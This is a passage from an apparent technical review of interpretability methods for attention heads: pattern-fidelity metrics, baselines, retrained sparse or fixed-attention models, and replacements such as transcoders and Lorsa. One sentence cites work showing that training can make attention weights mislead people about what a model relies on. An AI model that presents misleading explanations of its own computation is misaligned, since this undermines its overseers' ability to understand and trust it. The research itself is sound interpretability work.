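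KL has the opposite problem, because it can grow with the number of positions. If the original puts nearly all its attention on one token and the replacement spreads it evenly, KL is about ln n for a query that can attend to n positions, or 0.69 at the second position and 6.9 at the thousandth. Reporting results separately by query position avoids mixing these cases. When Li and colleagues described the shape of their attention heads' patterns, they sampled queries only from the second half of each 4,096-token text.

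The way squared error is averaged can also make it smaller. Li and colleagues divide by the number of entries in the whole attention table, which is n² for a text of n tokens. The squared errors in a row sum to at most 2, so on a 1,000-token text this average can't exceed 0.002. It works for ranking heads at one text length, which is how they use it, but values from different lengths aren't comparable.

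As with output error, a low average can hide errors in the rows that matter most to the task. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) trained vision models to copy a teacher's attention, and their average KL from it, over layers and heads, was 0.017 nats. The average was 1.65 nats for a model fine-tuned from the teacher's weights without this constraint, and 2.15 for one trained from scratch. The copy was close, but its remaining errors were concentrated in the deepest layers, in the rows of the special token whose output the classifier uses.

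### Baselines

A KL of 0.1 may be impressive for one head and worthless for another. Patterns that ignore the content of the text provide a scale:

- a uniform pattern, which gives each of the n available positions 1/n
- a sink-only pattern, with all the attention on the first token
- a previous-token pattern, with all the attention one position back
- a corpus-mean pattern, in which the weight from position i to position j is the head's average over many texts

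The sink-only and previous-token patterns need a small weight at every other position for forward KL to be finite. Some heads attend almost entirely to the sink or to the previous token, and a replacement deserves little credit for matching those heads.

The corpus mean is the hardest of the four to beat on squared error, because no fixed pattern can do better. Li and colleagues give the proof. Let P be the head's pattern on a random text, P̄ its average over texts, and M any fixed pattern. Writing P − M as (P − P̄) + (P̄ − M) and squaring gives

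E‖P − M‖² = E‖P − P̄‖² + ‖P̄ − M‖²

where E is the average over texts and ‖·‖² the sum of squared entries. The cross term vanishes because P − P̄ averages to zero. Only the last term depends on M, and it is smallest when M = P̄. The mean is also a valid attention pattern, since averaging keeps the weights non-negative, the rows summing to one and the future positions at zero.

A natural normaliser is therefore E‖P − P̄‖², the variance of the pattern. Dividing the squared error by it gives the fraction of variance unexplained. The corpus mean then scores 1, so a replacement has to score below 1 to show that it responds to the text. Jermyn and colleagues counted a normalised error of about 0.25 or less as faithful. How strict such a threshold is depends on the normaliser. If the normaliser is the squared length of the original row, the sink-only row in the example above scores 0.02.

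The mean also minimises expected forward KL. For reverse KL, Li and colleagues show that the best fixed pattern is instead the softmax of the average scores. For total variation, a cruder pattern can have a lower expected error than the mean. If a head attends entirely to one token in 60% of texts and entirely to another in 40%, the mean pattern (0.6, 0.4) has an average total variation error of 0.48, while always choosing the first token gives 0.40.

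Replacing an attention head's pattern with a fixed one can have little effect on the model's loss. Li and colleagues wanted to save computation by fixing some heads' patterns partway through training, and they first tested the immediate effect in a model with 144 heads. Among the quarter of heads whose patterns varied least, replacing a single head's pattern with a fitted version of its corpus mean raised perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy) by 0.058% on average. A feature-based reconstruction of one of these heads could therefore leave the loss nearly unchanged without explaining anything about how the head responds to content.

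However, low variance does not prove that a head ignores content. Heads that spread their attention widely also tend to have low variance by this measure, because squared error tends to be small for diffuse rows. In the same model, the rank correlation between a head's variance and the spread of its attention was −0.80. After Li and colleagues controlled for spread and layer, variance still predicted how much replacing a head degraded the model, with a correlation of 0.54.

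### Patching the pattern into the original model

The metrics so far compare weights. Another kind of test runs the original model with the reconstructed pattern in place of the real one, keeping the original values. It measures the rise in cross-entropy or the KL divergence between the predictions made with each pattern. Since the values are unchanged, any difference in the predictions comes from the pattern. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* pairs its overlap score with this kind of test on six benchmarks, including HellaSwag, which tests common-sense completion.

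Researchers often convert the loss into a share recovered:

share recovered = (L_baseline − L_patched) / (L_baseline − L_original)

A value of 1 means no damage, 0 means no better than the baseline, and a negative value means worse than the baseline. Suppose the original loss is 3.00 and the patched loss is 3.02. The reconstruction recovers 90% if the baseline removes the head's output altogether (loss 3.20), but only 50% if the baseline uses the corpus-mean pattern (loss 3.04). The second figure is more relevant to whether the features explain what is specific to each text.

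Patching misses whatever output comparisons miss, including wrong patterns that don't hurt the model's predictions. A reconstruction that is accurate on average can also give poor predictions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that reconstruction and prediction quality disagreed in MLP layers. With a trained linear correction, models that kept only the most active neurons matched the original predictions better than transcoders did, although they left much more of the MLP output unexplained.

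It is unclear which pattern metric best predicts how much a replacement pattern damages the model. Li and colleagues inserted five kinds of fixed pattern into models, trained the models further, and compared each pattern's distance from the corpus mean with the final rise in perplexity. The rank correlation was 0.95 for squared error, 0.90 for total variation and 0.63 for KL. Each comparison involved only five patterns, one of which was the mean itself, and the further training let the models adapt. This is weak evidence against using KL to evaluate an explanation, particularly since nobody retrains the original model when testing a feature-based replacement.

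### Original inputs and accumulated errors

A replacement for layer 10 can read either the original model's residual stream or one that contains the errors of the replacements in layers 1 to 9. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* makes the same distinction for MLPs, between a full replacement model and a local one that corrects the transcoders' errors at every layer.

Original inputs are the cleaner test of whether a replacement computes the right pattern, because errors in earlier layers can't cause a mismatch. Full replacement tests whether the parts work together as a model, but errors can build up considerably. Kamath and colleagues tried either replacing attention layers with multitoken transcoders or adding features for each attention layer's output. They rejected both because errors accumulated across layers until error terms dominated their graphs.

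In Li and colleagues' tests, replacing the 36 lowest-variance heads one at a time raised perplexity by 0.058% each, which would come to about 2.1% if the increases simply added. Replacing all 36 together raised it by 5.1%. They measured the two figures on different texts, so the ratio is approximate, but the single-head tests clearly understated the joint effect.

If a replacement's attention pattern gets worse in the full model, running the original attention layer on the same inputs, which contain errors from earlier layers, helps identify the cause. If the original head's pattern changes just as much, the errors from earlier layers are the cause. If it stays the same, the replacement is more sensitive to errors than the original head.

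### When new heads do not correspond to old ones

Everything so far assumes that each new head has an original counterpart, which is not true of the thousands of heads in Lorsa, from He and colleagues. Heads are also hard to match between ordinary models. *KDFP* (2026), which trains small language models to imitate large ones, leaves attention heads out of its training objective because it is hard to guarantee that a head in one model has the same function as a head in the other.

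The simplest way to pair heads for comparison is by similarity or position, but the result depends heavily on the matching rule. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate it that has half as many layers. Pairing layers in proportion to their depth gave an average cosine similarity of 0.894 between matched heads, while pairing layers with the same number gave 0.631 for the same attention patterns.

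With thousands of new heads, the best match for any original head will look good partly by luck. A fair procedure is to pick the pairs on one set of texts, score them on another, and repeat both steps with heads from an unrelated layer to measure how much similarity arises by chance. One-to-one matching is also too strict if several original heads share a function. When Jermyn and colleagues tied each feature of a multitoken transcoder to a single original head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error.

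An alternative is to build a target for each new head by mixing the original patterns:

target pattern for new head f = Σ w_fh × (pattern of original head h)

The weights w should reflect how much each original head contributes to what f does. Kamath and colleagues compute contributions of this sort between features. For a source feature s and a target feature t, head h contributes

a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) × (attention of h from t's position to s's position)

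where a is a feature's activation, v its direction, and O_h V_h the head's OV circuit. The part before the multiplication sign doesn't involve attention, so it can supply weights without reference to the pattern under test. Fitting the weights so that the mixture resembles the new head's pattern is riskier, because a dozen adjustable numbers can manufacture a good deal of agreement.

Mixtures may also contain negative weights. Jermyn and colleagues learned mixing weights for their features, and many features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. KL and JSD don't apply to rows with negative entries, but squared error and cosine similarity do.

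The third option does away with pairing and compares what each source token contributes to the layer's output. In the original layer, position j contributes to position i

c(i, j) = Σ_h P_h(i, j) x_j W_V^h W_O^h

where P_h is the pattern of head h and x_j the residual-stream vector at j. The same sum over the new heads gives ĉ(i, j), and a normalised error is Σ‖c − ĉ‖² / Σ‖c‖². The z patterns that He and colleagues compute for Lorsa heads follow a similar idea.

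This comparison is stricter than comparing outputs. In the earlier three-token example, the spread and focused rows produce the same output but draw it from different tokens, so their contributions differ. The comparison is also unaffected by harmless rescaling, such as a new head doubling the attention on a token and halving its value.

This comparison can't detect changes in one head's attention that are offset by changes in another's. In the two-head example from Yüksel and colleagues, the sparse and mixed patterns give every token exactly the same contribution. That is the right result if the question is which tokens influenced the output, but a claim about why a particular head attends where it does still requires comparing that head's own attention weights.

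## Models that keep their performance while their attention patterns change

Many attention patterns can produce the same output, but trained models might still learn similar ones. Researchers have tested this by forcing whole models to attend elsewhere, usually while training the rest of the model to compensate, and performance often hardly drops. These experiments show that a good loss is weak evidence of where a model attends, but because they study altered models, they don't explain how the original models compute their outputs.

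### The dispute over attention as explanation

The early experiments used text classifiers, whose attention weights many researchers read as a measure of how much each word influenced the decision. Jain and Wallace disputed this in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They found that the weights correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance. They also kept the trained model's parameters fixed, searched directly for different attention weights, and found some that produced nearly the same predictions.

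Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). Their main objection was that no model may ever learn to produce a freely chosen set of weights. They therefore trained new models, with divergence from the original attention as part of the training objective. They also pointed out that the other importance measures aren't ground truth, so a weak correlation with them doesn't discredit attention. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi et al., 2020) then showed that training can produce attention weights that mislead people about what a model uses.

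Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) ran both kinds of adversarial experiment on the same data in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*. Their classifiers turned each token into a vector, averaged the vectors using a single row of attention weights, and classified the average. Some were BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read the text in both directions, and others were small transformers. The table shows accuracy, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original attention in brackets.

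| Classifier and dataset | Original | Parameters frozen | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDb (sentiment) | 0.90 | 0.76 (0.67) | 0.90 (0.67) |
| BiLSTM, SST (sentiment) | 0.82 | 0.76 (0.62) | 0.82 (0.61) |
| BiLSTM, 20News (topic) | 0.91 | 0.78 (0.67) | 0.91 (0.67) |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.89 | 0.71 (0.62) | 0.87 (0.64) |
| Transformer, SST | 0.79 | 0.76 (0.57) | 0.78 (0.57) |
| Transformer, 20News | 0.91 | 0.87 (0.62) | 0.92 (0.62) |

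The new patterns' divergence from the originals was 82% to 97% of the maximum of 0.693. With frozen parameters, accuracy fell by 3 to 18 points. After retraining, no classifier was more than two points below the original.

Wiegreffe and Pinter were right that the two designs differ, but the learned patterns are stronger evidence against using attention as an explanation, because a model can learn to attend almost anywhere and still classify well.

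The likely reason is that a retrained encoder can move information between positions. If "terrible" decides a film review, the encoder can write its effect into the vector at "film", and attending to "film" then works as well as attending to "terrible". Meister and colleagues found that the vectors mix information this way. They measured how evenly a text's tokens influence each vector, on a scale from 0 (one token has all the influence) to 1 (all tokens have equal influence). The averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93.

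Accuracy on a two-way choice is an even looser test than cross-entropy because it depends only on which label has the higher probability. A replacement for one attention layer also has less freedom than these retrained classifiers, because it receives the original model's vectors and so can't move information between positions before attending. However, it can learn new values, which the frozen classifiers could not.

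### Removing more than 99% of the attention

Language models have to predict every next token, which leaves less room for error than a two-way choice. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, nevertheless removed nearly all the attention in two of them. They added a gate to every connection (or "edge") between a query position i and a key position j:

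gate(i, j) = 1 with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), otherwise 0

output = [gate ⊙ softmax(QKᵀ / √d)] V

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. A closed gate sets an attention weight to exactly zero. The formula adds no new parameters, so a pretrained model can start from its existing ones.

Training then minimises the expected number of open gates, subject to a limit τ on the cross-entropy:

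minimise Σ E[open gates in layer l], subject to cross-entropy ≤ τ

In practice this becomes a single objective, Σ E[open gates] + λ(cross-entropy − τ), with a self-adjusting multiplier λ. While the loss is below the limit, λ falls and the pressure to close gates dominates. When the loss rises above the limit, λ grows until predictions recover. Draye and colleagues also penalized the KL divergence between the sparse model's predictions and the original's, so training pushed the sparse model to match the original's outputs even as closing gates changed its attention patterns.

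| Model | Original loss | Limit τ | Final loss | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo (7 billion parameters) | 2.24 | 2.29 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

The abstract describes this as retaining the original pretraining loss, which is a slight overstatement because perplexity rises by about 2% for GPT-2 and 5% for OLMo. These increases are still small compared with the change in the attention patterns. GPT-2 processed texts of 64 tokens, for which a causal pattern has 2,080 entries, so 0.22% leaves about five entries per head, and most queries in an average head attend to nothing.

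Each row of ordinary attention has to sum to one, so a head can't attend to nothing. The gated version allows this because it doesn't rescale the surviving weights, and its gates depend on the absolute level of the scores, which doesn't affect the softmax. If all the scores in a row are very negative, every gate closes and the head writes nothing. This probably explains why the attention sinks disappeared. In the original GPT-2, heads in the later layers put much of their attention on the first token, but in the last seven of the sparse model's 12 layers, that share is close to zero.

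The sparse OLMo also performed similarly to the original on a range of benchmarks. In a preliminary test with 8,192-token contexts, a sparse version of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 kept about 0.4% of its edges. This sparse version found a sentence hidden in a long text 91.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for an ordinary version trained on the same data.

The sparse model's attention patterns had little in common with those of the original GPT-2. For each sparse head with k open edges, Draye and colleagues took the k largest weights of the same head in the original model and counted how many were in the same positions as the open edges. The overlap was 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. Each sparse head started out as an original head, which mostly removes the usual difficulty of deciding which heads to compare.

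However, the sinks may account for part of the disagreement. Many of the original's largest weights presumably fall on the first token, where the sparse model puts almost none. The overlap might be considerably higher if the first token were left out, so these percentages are weak evidence about how much of the attention to ordinary words moved.

### Simpler circuits in a different model

Sparse post-training is meant to make models easier to interpret, and Draye and colleagues illustrate this aim with a toy example. They trained two four-layer transformers with one head per layer to add two-digit numbers, one of them with a penalty on open gates. Both get the sums right. The ordinary model spreads information about every digit over all positions, and no method is obvious from its attention patterns. In the sparse model, each digit of the answer first attends to the two digits it depends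 on, and the next layer attends to the carry only when there is one. Both models were trained from scratch, so the sparse one is a separate solution to the same problem, not a simplified version of the ordinary one.

For the language models, simplicity was measured by circuit size, the number of heads or edges that must stay active to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. The tasks included identifying who receives a gift in a sentence about two people and completing a date range with a later year. Sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges than the originals. On a copying task, the sparse GPT-2 needed nine heads, while the original needed 61.

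Part of the reduction in edge counts comes from the sparse models having 227 to 455 times fewer edges to begin with. A task's circuit therefore takes up a larger share of the remaining edges than it did in the original model.

Sparse attention also simplified feature graphs. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and asked which attention heads carry the influence of one feature on another. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", features for "large" raise the probability of "small". In the sparse model, five heads carry 80% of that influence, compared with more than forty in the original. Computing the attribution for one graph took minutes instead of hours.

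But explaining those five heads explains only the post-trained GPT-2. Someone who wants to know why the original model predicts "small" still has to study the original, because the experiment doesn't show that its forty heads do the same thing in a messier way. When Draye and colleagues ranked heads by their importance to a task, the top heads in the two models overlapped by only 40–50%. They expect such differences from the method and don't claim that it preserves the original circuits.

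A short list of edges can also look more informative than it is. It identifies the positions a head attends to, but the vectors at those positions may contain information from many other words. Meister and colleagues found that replacing softmax with sparsemax, a variant that produces exact zeros, lowered the rank correlation between attention and the importance of the input words from 0.67 to 0.44 in their IMDb transformer. For the BiLSTM on SST, however, the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.45. These results are a reason for caution about sparse attention, but they don't show that sparsity generally makes attention harder to interpret.

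### Fixed patterns and no patterns

Gates still vary with the text, unlike the fixed patterns that Li and colleagues used. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues fixed the attention patterns of some heads halfway through training, usually at a compressed version of the corpus mean, then kept training the rest of the model, including those heads' values.

Fixing the attention patterns in a quarter of the heads of a 124-million-parameter model raised its final perplexity by 0.77%, and fixing half raised it by 2.49%. For a model with a billion parameters, the increases were 0.51% and 2.03%. The choice of pattern made little difference when a quarter of the heads were fixed. Across five kinds of pattern, including one built from random preferences for positions and distances, perplexity rose by 0.66% to 0.78%.

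The selected heads were those whose patterns originally varied least. Choosing heads at random instead nearly doubled the increase in perplexity at the 25% rate. Some of the selected heads also contributed little to performance even with their original patterns. Removing the selected heads at the 50% rate raised perplexity by 3.03%, only about half a percentage point more than fixing their patterns.

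Timing made a much bigger difference. When Li and colleagues fixed a quarter of the heads at any point between 25% and 60% of the way through training, performance worsened by about 0.7%. When they waited until training was over, so the model could not adapt, it worsened by 8.17%. The finished model therefore depended on how those heads responded to the text, but a model with time to adjust could perform almost as well without that response.

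Models with similar perplexity also behaved very differently on a recall task. The researchers trained several of these models to recall which value belonged to which key, using texts with eight pairs, and then tested them on texts with 64. The model with a quarter of its heads fixed got 54.4% right, while the model with ordinary attention and two models with heads removed got between 26.2% and 29.0%. The higher score may be useful in engineering, but the difference is a reason to doubt that studying the altered model would explain the ordinary one.

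Some replacements have no attention pattern, so pattern fidelity is undefined for them, but their output can still be close to the original's. In *From Sparsity to Simplicity*, Ren, Collins and colleagues (2026) replaced attention layers in image classifiers with recurrent modules, which process tokens in sequence and never compute attention weights. They trained each module to match the output of the layer it replaced, along with the final classification. Replacing three late layers preserved the accuracy of a model that already ignored many of its tokens, and layers with sparser attention were easier to replace. Replacing every layer worked well in small models but left a clearer gap in larger ones.

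### Switching patterns without retraining

Retraining makes it hard to tell how much of the original pattern mattered. Shen and colleagues provide some evidence from models that can run with either full or sparse attention on the same weights. Full attention lets each query attend to all earlier tokens, while sparse attention limits it to at most 256, in blocks that the model selects.

The paper that introduces SSA compares three models with a billion parameters each. The first was trained with full attention only, and the second with MoBA, an earlier method that trains with sparse attention only. The third was trained with SSA, which alternates between full and sparse attention and trains each layer to give similar outputs in both modes. Accuracy is the average over four common-sense benchmarks.

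| Training | KL, sparse against full | Perplexity, full | Perplexity, sparse | Accuracy, full | Accuracy, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 0.066 | 15.28 | 15.97 | 60.39% | 60.27% |
| MoBA | 0.102 | 16.68 | 16.54 | 58.86% | 58.73% |
| Full attention | 0.149 | 15.13 | 17.05 | 60.01% | 59.62% |

Sparse perplexity rises with KL divergence across the three models, but it also depends on how good each model was to begin with. The damage from sparse attention is better measured by the change in perplexity from full to sparse attention, which is +4.5% for SSA, −0.8% for MoBA and +12.7% for the model trained with full attention. These changes don't follow the order of the divergences, since MoBA has a higher divergence than SSA but its perplexity falls slightly. The drops in accuracy do follow that order, at 0.12, 0.13 and 0.39 points, but differences this small are within the noise, and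 three models would match the order by chance one time in six.

The KL column also may not compare attention patterns. Shen and colleagues describe it as the divergence between sparse and full attention at the final layer. If it compared attention rows, the KL from full to sparse would be infinite, and the KL from sparse to full would equal −ln(share of attention kept). The models keep 53% to 71% of their full attention on average, so the KL from sparse to full would be at least 0.35 if the final layer is typical. The published figures are much smaller and in a different order. They may describe an unusual final layer, or they may compare the models' predictions, in which case the share kept is the table's only measure of pattern divergence.

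Limiting the full-attention model to 256 tokens per query raised its perplexity by an eighth, so at least some of the attention it lost had contributed to its predictions.

### Idle attention or rearranged attention

Two models with similar output loss do not necessarily have similar attention patterns. Sparse post-training supports this with two versions of GPT-2 whose losses differ by 0.02 but whose largest attention weights mostly fall in different places.

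GPT-2 can predict text nearly as well with 0.22% of its attention edges, but this doesn't show that the other 99.78% were unimportant in the original model, because training changed the rest of the model at the same time. Some of the deleted attention may have had no effect, and some may have carried information that the post-trained model now moves by another route. Draye and colleagues conclude that their method reorganises the computation and doesn't merely prune it. The result therefore doesn't establish that requiring a replacement to match the original pattern exactly is too strict.

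To separate the two possibilities, one could restrict the original GPT-2, without retraining it, to the edges that survive in the sparse GPT-2. The removed attention should go to the sink, since spreading it over the remaining tokens would exaggerate their contributions. If the loss barely changed, the removed attention had little effect in the original model too, and a replacement could leave it out with little error. If the loss rose sharply, the original model depended on that attention, and a replacement without it would describe a different computation.

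The closest existing results suggest that models can do without some heads' responses to the text, but need retraining to do without others. In Qwen3-4B (about four billion parameters), Li and colleagues fixed the patterns of the 10% of heads that varied least, with no further training, and average accuracy on five tasks fell by only 0.37 percentage points. Those heads' responses to the text seem to have been largely dispensable for those tasks. In the 124-million-parameter model, fixing a quarter of the heads reduced performance about twelve times as much without retraining as with it, so most of the retrained model's tolerance for fixed patterns came from the retraining.

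## Replacements trained to match attention outputs

A feature-based replacement leaves the original model intact, whereas retraining changes the model researchers set out to explain. Researchers run the original model, record an attention layer's inputs and outputs, and train the replacement to predict the outputs from the inputs. Some replacements reuse the original attention patterns. Others compute their own, and there appears to be no published measurement of how closely these match the originals.

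### Autoencoders on attention outputs

The simplest design is a sparse autoencoder trained on attention outputs. It takes the layer's output vector at one position and reconstructs it from a few active features. It has no attention of its own and runs after the original heads have computed theirs.

Researchers can still trace a feature back to its source tokens. The layer's output is a sum over heads and source positions, and a feature's activation (before any nonlinearity) is a dot product with that output, so it splits into the same terms:

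activation of f at position i = Σ_j Σ_h w_f · o_h(i, j)

Here w_f is the feature's encoder direction and o_h(i, j) is what head h moves from position j to position i. Summing over heads gives each token's share of the activation, a calculation called direct feature attribution. Every term contains the original attention weight from i to j, so the breakdown depends on the original pattern.

Jermyn and colleagues trained autoencoders of this kind and found broadly interpretable features, including some for induction. When they added these features to graphs of cross-layer transcoder features, the graphs showed the layer and position of each attention step. The improvement was smaller than they expected because many of the new features were easy to guess from the old graphs. As with frozen patterns, the features don't explain why the model attended where it did. The mix of heads behind a feature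 also changes from prompt to prompt, so the feature has no fixed pattern to compare.

### Multitoken transcoders

A multitoken transcoder gives each feature a fixed recipe for combining the original patterns. It works in three steps:

1. Encode: s_f(j) is the activation of feature f on token j, computed from the layer's input.
2. Move: t_f(i) = Σ_j P_f(i, j) s_f(j), where P_f = Σ_h w_fh A_h + w_f0 I.
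3. Decode: the output at position i is Σ_f t_f(i) d_f, where d_f is the direction that feature f writes.

A_h is the original pattern of head h, and I is a pattern in which every token attends only to itself. The weights w_f make up the feature's head-loading vector, which is learned in training and is the same for every text.

Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on single layers of an 18-layer model, using squared error plus sparsity penalties. Many features had readable attention patterns, including one that attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Features for induction drew mainly on heads already known to perform induction, which suggests the mixing weights are meaningful.

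The transcoder reuses the original attention patterns, but it can show how they combine. The single-head versions needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and they more often connected tokens with no apparent relation. Jermyn and colleagues treat both results as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

Some of the difference in feature counts would appear even without superposition, because a feature that can mix all the heads has more parameters than a feature limited to one head. A fairer baseline might let features mix the same number of attention patterns from an unrelated layer. The lower quality of the single-head features is harder to explain by this flexibility alone.

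Jermyn and colleagues also tested whether what attention moves can be separated from where attention moves it. They trained an encoder only to reconstruct activations at one position, then used a single-head decoder to move its features between tokens. Except at very low feature counts, this did about as well as or worse than single-head transcoders whose encoders were free to learn what attention moves. The features were also much harder to interpret. The information a unit moves seems to help define the unit, so comparing attention patterns alone covers only part of what defines it.

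### The attention replacement layer

Before the transcoders, Jermyn and colleagues trained a wide layer of new heads, with new queries and keys, to reproduce the original layer's output. Each new head was supposed to be one attention feature.

Output error alone doesn't determine how to divide a layer's work among the heads, so they looked for a penalty that would favour a sensible division. The one with the properties they wanted charges each head

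[N(W_QK) · N(W_OV)]^β, with ½ < β < 1

where N is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. It measures the matrix's total strength over all the directions it uses.

Suppose the original layer contains four independent skip-trigrams, rules in which an earlier token and the current one together predict the next ("keep … in" predicts "mind"), and each rule uses one direction of strength 1 in the QK circuit and one in the OV circuit. A single head holding all four rules has a penalty of (4 × 4)^β, which is 8 for β = 0.75. Four separate heads have a total penalty of 4, so splitting the rules across heads lowers the penalty.

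Induction differs because any match between tokens should allow any content to be copied. If it matches on four directions and copies four, the penalty for a single head is again 8, but single-direction heads would have a total penalty of 16 because each combination needs its own head. The penalty therefore keeps induction in one head. If β were below ½, the skip-trigrams would also stay in one head, and if β were above 1, induction would be split across several.

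Training produced some heads for particular skip-trigrams and others that seemed to do induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that their training setup was poorly optimised. They found it hard to run many heads efficiently, and they had many settings to choose without a clear metric for comparing them. They still think the approach can probably work, though not easily. Similarity to the original attention patterns might have served as part of that metric, although new heads are hard to match to old ones. They report no such comparison.

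### How Lorsa computes its output

Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, keeps the wide layer and makes each head much simpler. He and colleagues trained it on every layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model with 12 heads per layer, and of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32. A Lorsa layer has about 6,000 heads in the first case and 32,000 in the second. It processes a text as follows:

1. Query and key weights produce attention patterns from the layer's input, exactly as in an ordinary head.
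2. Each Lorsa head f reads a single number from every token, v_f(j) = x_j · w_f, where x_j is the input vector at position j.
3. The head averages these numbers using its attention pattern A, which gives z_f(i) = Σ_j A(i, j) v_f(j).
4. At each position, only the K heads with the largest z stay active. K is 64 for Pythia and 128 for Llama.
5. Each active head writes its z along one fixed direction, and the layer's output is the sum.

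An ordinary Pythia head moves 64 numbers from one token to another, while a Lorsa head moves only one number. This restriction is based on the idea that a feature is a single direction, so a head that moves information along one direction should be easier to interpret.

Queries and keys remain full-sized, so giving every Lorsa head its own would be impractical. Groups of heads instead share one set of query and key weights, with 64 heads per group in Pythia and 128 in Llama. Heads in the same group have identical attention patterns, so a Pythia layer with 6,000 Lorsa heads has only 96 distinct patterns to compare with the original 12, and a Llama layer has 256 to compare with 32. Matching new heads to the original ones is still a problem, but sharing weights makes it much smaller.

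Training uses 800 million tokens and minimises the squared difference between Lorsa's output and the original layer's.

### z patterns and attention patterns

The pictures that He and colleagues use to show what a Lorsa head does are mostly z patterns. A head's activation is a sum over source tokens, and the z pattern lists the terms:

z pattern from i to j = A(i, j) v_f(j)

An attention pattern contains only the first factor. The entries of a z pattern can be negative, and they sum to the head's activation rather than to one.

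The z pattern and the attention pattern can look very different. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on a sink whose value is 0.01, and 0.1 on token B, whose value is 5. The z pattern has 0.009 at the sink and 0.5 at B, so B accounts for 98% of the activation with a tenth of the attention. The z pattern is therefore a good guide to which token influenced the output, but it can misrepresent how the softmax distributed attention.

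When Llama-3.1-8B is given the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads bring information about the first number to the final position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three more heads identify 62 in the same way.

The two last-digit heads are numbered 20,931 and 20,947. If groups consist of consecutive heads, as they do in OpenMOSS's software documentation, *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, both are in the same group of 128 and have exactly the same attention pattern. In that case they differ only in what they read from the tokens, and comparing attention patterns would not show the difference.

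He et al. also tested how interpretable the heads are. They had GPT-4o explain a head from examples and then predict its activations or z patterns on other texts. Across 24 layer-by-layer comparisons with autoencoder features, Lorsa scored higher in six and lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. This is a respectable result for interpretability, but an interpretable head can still select tokens in a way the original model does not.

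### Starting from the original query and key weights

The published experiment closest to a test of Lorsa's patterns compared three ways to set the query and key weights. For each, He et al. measured the fraction of the output variance that Lorsa left unexplained (FVU).

| Query and key weights | FVU |
|---|---|
| Random start, then trained | 11.3% |
| Original weights, then trained | 11.2% |
| Original weights, kept fixed | 12.4% |

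Given the same inputs, the fixed version computes the original attention patterns exactly, but its output error is the highest of the three. He et al. conclude that training adds information to the query and key weights that the original weights lack.

The extra error comes from combining the original patterns with a limit on active heads. The patterns alone can't cause it, because the original layer uses the same ones and reproduces its own output perfectly. If two original heads perform one function together, a fixed-pattern Lorsa may need a separate head for each of their patterns, while a Lorsa free to learn its own patterns could learn a single one that performs the whole function. That would be consistent with attention superposition.

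The difference could also arise because the fixed version has fewer parameters to train and probably fewer distinct patterns, since there are too few original heads to fill all of Lorsa's places without copies. The difference is about a tenth of the error, and the results include no repeated runs to show how much of it is noise.

The same figures can be used against the case for new patterns. Lorsa explains 87.6% of the variance with the original patterns and 88.7% when it can learn its own, a gain of only about one percentage point. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that single-head transcoders need two to four times as many active features to reach a given error. If adding features reduces the error slowly, a small difference in error can correspond to a large difference in the number of features.

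Training from the two starts could produce different patterns even though the errors in the first two rows are nearly equal. The trained patterns might be close to the original ones for both starts, only one, or neither.

The 11% of variance that Lorsa leaves unexplained also doesn't measure how often it attends to the wrong place. He et al. found that Lorsa's errors resemble those of autoencoders trained on the same attention outputs, both in which tokens they affect and in their direction. An autoencoder takes the output as its input and doesn't compute attention, so much of the shared error probably comes from describing the output with a few active features. Lorsa's error is generally higher than the autoencoder's, and wrong attention could account for some of the difference.

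### How much freedom the queries and keys need

He and colleagues had hoped to make the QK circuits one-dimensional too, but it didn't work. The original queries and keys in Pythia-160M have 64 dimensions, and output error rose sharply whenever Lorsa's had fewer, with texts of both 256 and 1,024 tokens.

The test held the total number of parameters constant. Each Lorsa head is allotted as many parameters as four vectors the length of the residual stream. Its value and output directions use two of these, and its share of the query and key weights uses the other two. With 32 dimensions instead of 64, half as many heads share each set of query and key weights, so the layer has twice as many separate circuits. The result therefore shows that many narrow circuits work less well than fewer wide ones with the same total number of parameters.

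Reducing the number of circuits below the original number of heads was also harmful. Above that number, Lorsa heads could share query and key weights with little loss.

These limits suggest that reproducing the output requires about as much capacity for choosing which tokens to attend to as the original layer has. He and colleagues suggest that units may need several dimensions, since an induction head, for instance, has to match many different "the previous token was X" features. Jermyn and colleagues met a similar obstacle with one-dimensional features in QK diagonalization, which trains on the patterns directly. The test measured only output error, so it does not show whether a replacement with enough capacity to compute the original patterns actually computes them.

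### Tracing Lorsa heads to original heads

To find out how Lorsa heads relate to the original ones, He and colleagues wrote each Lorsa head's output as a combination of the outputs of the original heads:

output of Lorsa head f ≈ c₁o₁ + c₂o₂ + … + c₁₂o₁₂

The original outputs are generally not perpendicular, so the method is called oblique projection. The paper averages the shares over more than a million tokens, then counts how many original heads are needed to account for over 90% of each Lorsa head.

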